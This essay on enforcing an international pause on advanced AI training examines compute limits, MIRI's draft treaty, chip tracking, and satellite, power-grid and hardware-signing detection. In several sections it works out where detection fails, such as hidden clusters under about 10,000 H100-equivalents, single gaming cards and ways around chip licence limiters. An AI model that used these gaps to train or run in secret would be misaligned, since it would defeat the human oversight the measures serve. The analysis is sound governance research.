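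Preparing data takes skilled people, modest computers and existing models. A developer who wants a million worked solutions to mathematics problems can have a model write them and a program check them. A ceiling on training compute would not restrict this work, because it requires running a model, not training one. Changing the training texts produced the largest single saving in nanochat's series of cheap GPT-2 runs.

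Distillation would also continue, but its gains would end once developers had transferred the abilities of the last models trained before the pause into smaller ones, because there would be no stronger models to copy.

### MIRI's ban on research

A ceiling alone would let methods keep improving, so MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for them. The first is the laptop argument, since the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor shrink as fast as methods improve. The second is that progress can jump without warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. The third is that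 an approach unlike today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

The ban would cover research towards superintelligence and research that would undermine the treaty's inspections, such as ways to make forbidden training harder to detect. It would start with certain kinds of machine learning and could expand to other approaches if they looked dangerous. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal.

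To check compliance, governments would watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits under supervision. These runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

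The list makes a secret discovery hard to use. A company that found a better architecture could not train with it in a monitored data centre without getting caught, so it would need hidden chips as well as a hidden research team. But the list does not apply to runs too small to require supervision, and researchers can do useful experiments at that scale. If one of their discoveries made small runs dangerous, the list would no longer help.

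### Stopping chips

Governments could enforce a ban on better chips more easily than a ban on better algorithms. A new generation of chips requires factories that cost billions of dollars and lithography machines that only ASML makes, whereas researchers can develop an algorithm without either and publish it online. Scher and colleagues would track new AI chips from the factory and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but they would not close the factories. They note that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. They rejected this option so that people could keep using today's AI.

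A middle course would let factories keep making the current generation of chips but bar them from introducing a better one. This would remove the fastest route to a home computer that can train large models. It would not freeze prices, because manufacturers usually make a mature product more cheaply over time, and engineers could still design chips for the old production lines that are better suited to training. It would also deny faster phones, medical scanners and weather forecasts to people who have nothing to do with AI, which is why Belrose expected political resistance.

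### The argument over whether society can simply stop

In 2026, people who all wanted to slow AI argued online over whether measures like these could delay or prevent the training of a superintelligence on a laptop. One side thought such training is probably possible in principle. They said today's training is so inefficient that rules about as intrusive as nuclear inspections, such as a ban on AI data centres or powerful chips, might delay it by years or even decades, and that governments should take that opportunity. But they expected someone to build superintelligence eventually unless governments adopted much more invasive controls.

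The other side replied that "eventually" could mean more than a hundred years. Algorithms and chips improve because people work on them. Society could stop making better transistors if Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, were going to put dangerous training within everyone's reach, and it could stop research on algorithms for the same reason. It could also use the intervening decades to develop chips that run only approved programs, as phones and game consoles already do. On this view, enforcing a pause wouldn't require searching every home for laptops that can train a superintelligence, because no one would have made such laptops.

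The table above supports this claim if both bans work. With chips frozen and experiments limited, the gap takes well over a century to close, even at the lower value of β. If research continues at its old pace, freezing chips adds only about three years. The claim of a century therefore depends mainly on stopping algorithmic progress, which is harder than freezing chips.

Defenders of a pause pointed to nuclear weapons, saying that governments discourage work on cheaper bombs and few people attempt it. A critic answered that the example shows how late governments step in. Since the 1970s, physicists have studied how to separate uranium isotopes with lasers and have mostly published their work freely, though the method could one day make enrichment cheap and easy to hide. The authorities would probably investigate someone who was building a machine to enrich uranium by the kilogram, but not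 someone who was inventing a new laser. One defender accepted this and thought the same level of enforcement would be enough for AI. Basic computer science would continue, but the authorities would act against anyone who published a method that doubled training efficiency, and companies would stop paying for such work.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparing it to nuclear weapons encourages false hopes about how well countries can control the spread of models. AI's generality weakens the comparison most for research, because almost everyone who builds software can use a more efficient training method, while few people outside governments want a better bomb.

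The two sides differed most over who would make the decisive discoveries. The defender was about 85 per cent confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough to delay them, because independent researchers would not make them soon. A critic thought theorists might find a far more efficient kind of learning without industrial resources. The historical evidence is mixed. Progress has been fastest while companies were spending the most, but eight chips were enough to show that the transformer worked.

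The defender also conceded that the stigma and the laws would probably break down eventually, as nuclear agreements might. The remaining time would then be shorter than before, because other sciences would have advanced. Both sides therefore expect a pause to end, one because technology will make it unenforceable and the other because people will stop supporting it.

### Why research is hard to police

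Research on training methods needs little equipment. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. They were studying past progress, but someone looking for a new method could use the same machines. Inspectors looking for large clusters would not find this work.

The results are also hard to distinguish from ordinary speech. A better training method may be a few equations or a page of code, and its author may be working on something harmless. A critic of research bans imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a dataset meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use. India's lenient regulator has approved the work. Foreign academics notice that the model also seems smarter, but the standard tests show no difference and the paper is too vague for anyone to reconstruct the method. Without a clear measurement,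 other governments would have to decide whether India had broken the agreement. Someone must also decide in advance which research is permissible, and critics quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* object to an elite making that decision.

A state could also hide a research programme from the start. Plan A, a proposed international deal that would limit computing power and slow algorithmic research, tries to account for this. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of producing AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then at about 50 per cent. These guesses reflect poorly on the deal, even though they come from people who favour it.

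Secrecy would also slow anyone who broke the ban. Open publication lets thousands of researchers build on each other's results, test them and discard the bad ones. A hidden team would have to do most of this alone, and any recruit might inform on it. Even an imperfectly enforced ban might cut the rate of progress several-fold, which would add years or decades to a long pause, though a lucky discovery could still happen.

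### When AI systems do the research

All these measures rely on research needing skilled people, whom governments can count and question. Automation would make research less dependent on them, because AI systems do not need salaries or visas and the owner of enough chips can run many copies. Interviews and whistleblower schemes would have little effect on a project with three people and a thousand copies of a model.

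Companies already delegate some of this work to AI. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies say AI systems write a substantial fraction of their code, but writing code is not the same as having an original idea. The AI system that improved nanochat experimented on a small model, as researchers would have to during a pause, but it cut the training time by only about a tenth.

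Much of research consists of writing code, running experiments and adjusting settings, and AI systems could take over much of this work even if they were poor at finding new methods. It is uncertain when they might do the whole job. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

Better automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes in its main model that labour is not a constraint, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would add nothing. An appendix relaxes this assumption by treating research as a mixture of compute and labour. If labour had a weight of 0.3 and λ were 1, a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress by a factor of 1,000^0.3, or about 8. During a pause with fixed compute, AI researchers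 might then do in five years what would have taken people forty.

They might also set off a feedback loop, in which better methods produce better AI researchers, who find still better methods. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much a given increase in research effort improves the methods, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. Epoch AI's reviewer came to think such an explosion less likely, because those estimates leave out the share of past progress that came from larger training runs. The reviewer did not rule it out, since improving the data might not require larger runs.

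Much depends on whether a pause begins before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point. They write that afterward governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would take more invasive measures.

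## The size of computer at which detection fails

Even as training methods improve, governments can enforce a pause for as long as dangerous training takes more chips than anyone can assemble unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory tried to find the size of computer at which enforcement stops being possible. They start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement.

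### Three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three sub-problems. Inspectors must stop the owners of monitored chips from using them for forbidden training and ensure that every new chip goes to a monitored site. They must also find existing chips outside monitored sites, which the paper calls detecting hidden capacity.

For each sub-problem, the paper looks for an *enforcement breaking point*, the compute threshold below which a measure stops working. For example, if satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a single rack of chips, the breaking point for satellite monitoring is somewhere between the two. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on chips inspectors already know about than on new or hidden ones.

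Monitoring a known site mostly requires effort. Inspectors can work in the building, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check the results. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting them with cables too slow for training but fast enough to run models. Methods such as DiLoCo, which reduce the traffic between machines, weaken this measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes another measure, in which each chip stops after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence. A software version might be ready within a year, but a well-funded owner could tamper with it. A tamper-proof hardware version would take several years to develop.

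If none of this gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. This works for a site of any size, so Koopmanschap and Barten think a falling threshold makes monitoring known chips more expensive but not impossible.

New chips are also fairly easy to control, since so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory, through testing and packaging, to its installation at a registered site. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members of the agreement could normally buy chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the unanimous approval of the executive council. The rule for machines is stricter because chips are usually used for only a few years, while a factory could go on supplying a country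 long after it had left the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would have to cover too.

A lower threshold makes it easier to divert enough chips to reach it. It might eventually also let someone build a small secret factory for simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the computers it supplies, so they conclude that the search for hidden computers would fail first.

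### Finding the chips that already exist

If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The hidden stock could not grow after that and would slowly wear out, but it might be large at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

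Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites that hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although Epoch looked only for large and visible sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Inspectors can look for the heat of a site that appears in no records. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A facility with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so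 a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above.

A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

An experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer supports this account. He built a program that classifies satellite images and tested it on known data centres. It detected all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

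Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw 10 megawatts day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern of use, but inspectors could visit them all. By contrast, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and the United States alone has millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much. Smaller sites also leave inspectors less evidence, because they employ fewer people and generate fewer permits and sales records.

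All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The paper covers only chips made for AI and leaves gaming cards to later research, which is a serious omission for the laptop argument. An RTX 5090, a gaming card sold in shops, has about a fifth of an H100's top speed. If large numbers of these cards can do the same work, as the Pluralis runs suggest, inspectors would have to search for far more than 20.2 million chips. The breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore applies only to data-centre hardware.

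### Where the proposals set the limit

Among the proposals that name a limit, the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues both set the highest. The last column of the table shows how many H100s someone would need to exceed each limit within a year, if the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | H100s needed to exceed the ban in a year |
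|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10^22 | 80 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | none given | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80,000 |

Miotti and colleagues would also cap computing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 10,000 H100s at top speed, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. A facility with 10,000 H100s happens to be the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Developers would need a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s under the first plan and above 10^18 under the second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Satellites would probably miss clusters of either size.

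MIRI's limit is the lowest of the four and is below the compute used for several existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI explains in a LessWrong post that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. Companies can predict how a model's error on its training task will fall as they add compute, but not which abilities the model will gain. Those predictions also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI suspects that the best current models are close to some dangerous abilities, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve more.

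MIRI admits it is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods known when the agreement begins. It is also betting that secret research after that date would not reduce the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which developers could train without asking anyone.

A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring these runs would also show the inspectors how much capability a given amount of compute was producing, so they could adjust the limits.

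A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take back published weights, but Scher and colleagues think they can still prevent large modifications to the models.

### Clusters of sixteen chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a FLOP limit on a training run they do not know about. The draft treaty therefore also limits each cluster outside monitored sites to the computing capacity of 16 H100s. The limit would cover other hardware that works well for AI, so about 80 connected gaming cards would also reach it.

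Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues thought a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they mention eight as a possibility for later.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to exceed each ban's limit at that rate.

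| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | usually |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years | not reliably |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years | no |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years | no |

MIRI estimates that the 16 chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, rather than five years. It assumes the chips use a less precise number format, in which an H100 can do twice as many operations per second, and run at half of that higher speed, which equals full speed in the usual format. MIRI calls such a run "unprecedentedly long" and thinks someone might detect it.

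A legal cluster would therefore be too slow to be much use for breaking the ban. Clusters just above the size limit are more worrying. A hundred H100s would exceed the ban's limit on training compute in less than ten months, and a thousand would exceed it in a month. Satellites would probably not detect either cluster. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard a cluster of 1,000 chips would be to find, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

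The draft treaty's timetable shows the same difficulty. The text requires countries to register every cluster above the limit within 120 days. An appendix gives an expected schedule in which countries register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth and 100 by the hundredth, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Inspectors would work in this order because large clusters could be used to break the ban soonest and are the easiest to find.

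The smallest facilities that satellites can reliably find are more than 600 times the size of the cluster limit. For clusters between those sizes, enforcement would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. These might be enough for companies and universities, which mostly buy chips openly and have a lot to lose. They are weaker evidence about a rival government, which can order its own agencies not to report. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's work, although a treaty between them would depend on it.

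If satellites were the only means of detection, the lowest ban they could support would be the amount of compute that 10,000 H100s can perform in the longest run anyone would attempt. For a run of one year this is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A ban at 10^27 FLOP is well above this level, and bans at 10^24 and 10^25 are far below it. Aguirre and Miotti et al. therefore chose a limit that governments could enforce today, but someone could train a dangerous system without exceeding it. MIRI chose a more cautious limit that governments could enforce only if people report what they know.

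A commenter on MIRI's post thought that MIRI should have given more weight to enforceability. If a superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP to train, which the commenter considered possible, one H100 at top speed could train it in 27 or 28 hours. No government could prevent that by looking for chips, so the commenter wanted a plan that does not depend on enforcing such a limit. MIRI had considered whether its limits were practical to monitor but gave this little weight. That choice is defensible if the main danger comes from companies that would obey the law, but less so if it comes from a secret state project.

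### Limits that have to fall

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for a numerical limit. But unlike the damage done by a kiloton, the capability produced by a FLOP increases every year. *Taking control* (2023) had already recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as about the size of ChatGPT. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size could achieve by late 2025 what had taken about 10^25 FLOP when the paper appeared. MIRI's cap is therefore looser than the same number was in 2023.

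To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower both the FLOP limit and the cluster limit as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would fall to one H100 in two and a half years, and if they improve tenfold, in a little over a year. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips. Scher and colleagues list eleven ways of locating chips, from satellites to sting operations, and do not rate any of them as useful for a single H100.

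*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or be large from the start. MIRI's low cap takes the second approach. Starting at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 gives governments about two extra years if methods improve threefold a year, and one extra year if they improve tenfold. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to extend that time.

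Someone must also have the power to lower the limits. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes regular reviews by a panel of experts, who would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This would work well for methods that companies use openly, although the panel would react only after someone had trained the more efficient model. The reviews would not detect methods that a secret project kept to itself.

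The largest computer that can escape detection can also grow, because satellites detect heat and not FLOP. If new chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, then after five years a 10-megawatt site would hold more than 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten mention this trend as one reason a given threshold gets harder to maintain. Tracking new chips would largely prevent this, since secret sites would have to use old ones. Controlling factories is therefore more valuable than a comparison of the three sub-problems suggests, because it keeps the hidden stock of chips from growing and from becoming more efficient. However, it can't stop better methods from making old chips more dangerous.

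Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments should start counting chips well before they decide on a pause, because chips spread among many small owners are hard to collect and a government that expects a ban may secretly stockpile them. He recommends that countries limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres. He also warns that there is no clear sign of when it will be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

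### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Everything so far assumes that training compute is a fair guide to how dangerous a model is. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputes this, pointing out that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Better data and methods account for much of the difference, and developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker found that none of the laws and orders that set limits at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP had justified the number.

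Hooker would replace fixed limits with one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentage of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. An adjustable limit makes sense for deciding which models deserve extra scrutiny, which was her subject, but it suits a pause badly. If every company trained larger models, a limit based on percentages would rise and allow the growth that a pause is meant to stop. An index that includes test results has a different drawback, since nobody can test a model before training it.

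Her criticism still matters for a pause, because it shows that a single compute threshold cannot separate safe training runs from dangerous ones. MIRI accepts much of this criticism, so it sets its threshold low. This protects against a dangerous model trained with surprisingly little compute, but it also forbids many harmless models.

Measuring training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute-based rules and found that all of them count the operations used to train a model and none imposes duties on those who run it. Among the proposals for a pause, *Keep the Future Human* is an exception because its limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s cover both training and running a model.

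Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone had copied a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find a machine smaller than the 16-chip clusters that MIRI already doubts it can monitor, rather than a building with cooling towers. A developer could promise to delete the model, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

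### Breakout time

Some advocates want to define a pause by *breakout time* instead of by an amount of compute. Breakout time is how long someone would need to get a dangerous system after starting to break the agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

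In its simplest form, a pause is enforceable if

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond.

Suppose detection and response each take six months. Inspectors must then find every cluster that could finish a dangerous run within a year. If the run takes 10^26 FLOP, that means every cluster of more than about 8,000 H100s, which is close to the smallest size satellites can detect. At 10^25 FLOP the threshold falls to about 800, and at 10^24 to about 80. Smaller clusters are harder to find, but as long as dangerous training takes a lot of compute, the extra time they need to finish a run makes up for this. Each time better methods halve the compute required, they also halve every hidden cluster's breakout time.

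The same calculation applies to a country that breaks the agreement openly. With 100,000 H100s in a registered data centre, a government that expelled the inspectors could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Other countries would know at once but would have only a month to act. Scher and colleagues think that gathering chips in known places helps, because other countries would know which buildings to disable. Their treaty would also allow limits on the number of AI chips produced each year, to keep any country from building up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

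In September 2026, one advocate of a pause proposed a target of two to three years. A year might be enough for governments to react, but the advocate wanted a wide margin because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. Governments could permit a more capable model and still meet the target if they also reduced the number of chips that anyone may own. If someone leaked a better training method, governments could tighten either limit to restore the margin. The advocate also suggested destroying the weights of the most capable existing models, since a violator who starts from a strong model has less work left and can use the model to speed it up.

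Breakout time takes account of things a fixed FLOP limit ignores, including existing models, the number of chips and help from AI researchers, but it is hard to measure. In Iran, inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium, and physicists knew roughly how much a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI requires, and progress towards one may accelerate as the models improve. A treaty based on a breakout time of two years would still have to set limits on chips and FLOP that inspectors could check, and experts from rival governments could disagree widely about what those limits should be.

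## What enforcement would require once small computers suffice

Suppose better methods and faster chips made it possible to train a dangerous AI on a single gaming computer in a year. Inspectors would have no data center to look for, and limits on computing clusters would not prevent the training. To keep the pause, a government would have to control the graphics cards people own, the programs they run or the methods researchers publish. It would also need every other government to do the same.

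The controls that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for known AI chips are hard to apply to home computers, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security.

### Registering and recalling graphics cards

A register would link each card to an owner. Shops would record serial numbers and buyers, people would report private sales, and inspectors would sometimes check that a card was where its owner said it was. New cards would be easier to register than those already sold, because so few companies make the chips. Nobody has a list of the cards already in bedrooms, offices and second-hand shops.

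Canada tried something similar with a register of ordinary rifles and shotguns. When Parliament passed the law in 1995, the government expected fees to cover almost all the costs of its firearms programme, leaving taxpayers to pay about C$2 million. In 2002 the auditor general reported that the programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the register in 2012.

Governments could instead buy the cards back. If people owned 200 million capable cards, buying them all at $500 each would cost $100 billion. Even if 95 per cent of owners complied, which would be a remarkable success, ten million cards would remain, and any one of them could do the forbidden training. Cards eventually wear out, but unused ones last much longer.

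### Hardware that checks what it runs

Governments could also ban the sale of cards that run unapproved programs. Before running a program, the chip would use a cryptographic key stored by its manufacturer to check that the program has a digital signature made with the matching secret key. Phones and game consoles already do this, and one participant in the 2026 online argument proposed requiring it for AI chips that cost more than about $1,000.

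Doing the check on the card protects privacy, because the authorities need not know what its owner is doing. Most people only play games or use commercial software and might never notice the restriction. But anyone who writes programs, such as a student or a scientist, would need somebody else's signature to run them. People who dislike such restrictions on phones can use an ordinary computer instead, but a law that covered all powerful hardware would remove that option. Whoever held the signing keys could also block programs that have nothing to do with AI.

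Nvidia has already tried restricting what gaming cards can do. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its cards, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that disabled the limiter, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. A company under legal orders would presumably try harder. But Nvidia only had to recognise one calculation, whereas training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which finished AI models and many scientific programs also use.

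A milder rule might let unsigned programs run at a twentieth of the card's speed. A one-year training run would then take twenty years. But someone with twenty cards could still finish in a year, and so could someone with one card after less than three years of threefold annual improvements in training methods. Governments would have to keep lowering the allowance or ban unsigned programs on these cards entirely.

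Verified hardware also has to arrive early, because it doesn't restrict cards already in use. If cards last about ten years, manufacturers would need to start selling restricted ones about ten years before home training becomes dangerous. On the trends described earlier, one card could match today's runs of 10^27 FLOP between about 2032 and 2045. Sales of unrestricted cards would therefore have to stop by 2035 at the latest, and at the fast end of the range they should have stopped in 2022. A pause that slowed research and chip development would delay these dates, and people who expect decades of warning are relying on those earlier restrictions to provide it.

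### Monitoring private computers

If unrestricted cards remained in use, the authorities would have to look for the training itself. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined how well electricity data could reveal it. A cluster of 16 H100s, about the largest that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered, draws around 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 average American homes. That would stand out on any household's meter, but a business could hide it within its normal consumption. Parshall estimates that finding such sites would often take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, some 30,000 a year.

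This makes the limit of 16 chips look more enforceable than MIRI feared, but the method doesn't work for a single gaming card. A computer with a top card draws about 0.8 kilowatts at full load. If cooling adds 60 per cent, the allowance Parshall uses for clusters, an average home running one around the clock would average about 2.5 kilowatts. That is below the threshold Sacramento's public utility once used to catch people growing cannabis, when it sent police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

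British Columbia made a larger effort against cannabis growers, whose equipment was mostly ordinary lamps and fans. By the early 2010s the growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and traced the difference. According to Parshall, it cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

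The 80 per cent refers to stolen electricity, not cannabis. A grower could stop stealing power and keep growing by paying the bill, buying a generator or moving the plants outdoors. The company also budgeted C$930 million for new meters across the province, though partly for ordinary billing. Courts limited how the authorities could use such information. In 2010 British Columbia's appeal court ruled that inspectors in the city of Surrey needed a warrant to enter homes that used a suspicious amount of electricity, and in 2025 a California judge ruled against Sacramento's practice of sending lists of such homes to the police. Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, and most provinces now let adults grow a few plants at home.

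Since electricity use can't reveal a single card, the remaining option is compulsory monitoring software on the computer. An owner could delete the software or disconnect the computer from the internet, so the card would have to stop working whenever the software was missing. Governments would then need both the verified hardware and the surveillance. The software would also raise false alarms. If it ran on 200 million computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each year, police would visit 20,000 innocent households.

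### Policing what people publish

A pause could also depend on keeping the necessary training method secret. Once small computers suffice, a ban on research would have to cover individuals working at home as well as companies and universities. Once the method was public, a ban on further research would come too late.

The American campaign against strong encryption shows how hard such limits can be to enforce. The US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, his supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. In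 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the code of an encryption program was protected speech, and the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

The controls did lead American companies to sell deliberately weakened encryption abroad for years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak versions, which let attackers read connections that users thought were secure.

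The authorities did better against cannabis because thousands of lamps used a lot of electricity, which the power company could measure. Copying a program uses almost no electricity. Home training falls between these cases. The computer has to run for months, but its electricity use looks ordinary, and the method can spread as easily as PGP did.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known attempt to describe complete enforcement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can start one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

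Szilard would want to keep this secret, but his colleagues would be unlikely to stop publishing unless he told them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the students and professors who lost their places would try to guess the reason, and one of those who guessed correctly would talk. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, at least one of them is almost certain to do so. If 1,000 people knew the secret and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 per cent.

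The government could try to remove the materials instead. Metal is too common to confiscate. The police could take glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Bostrom expects that after bombs had destroyed several cities, the government would use paid informers, frequent raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for anyone caught with forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the other one law and order collapse.

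He develops this into a general hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

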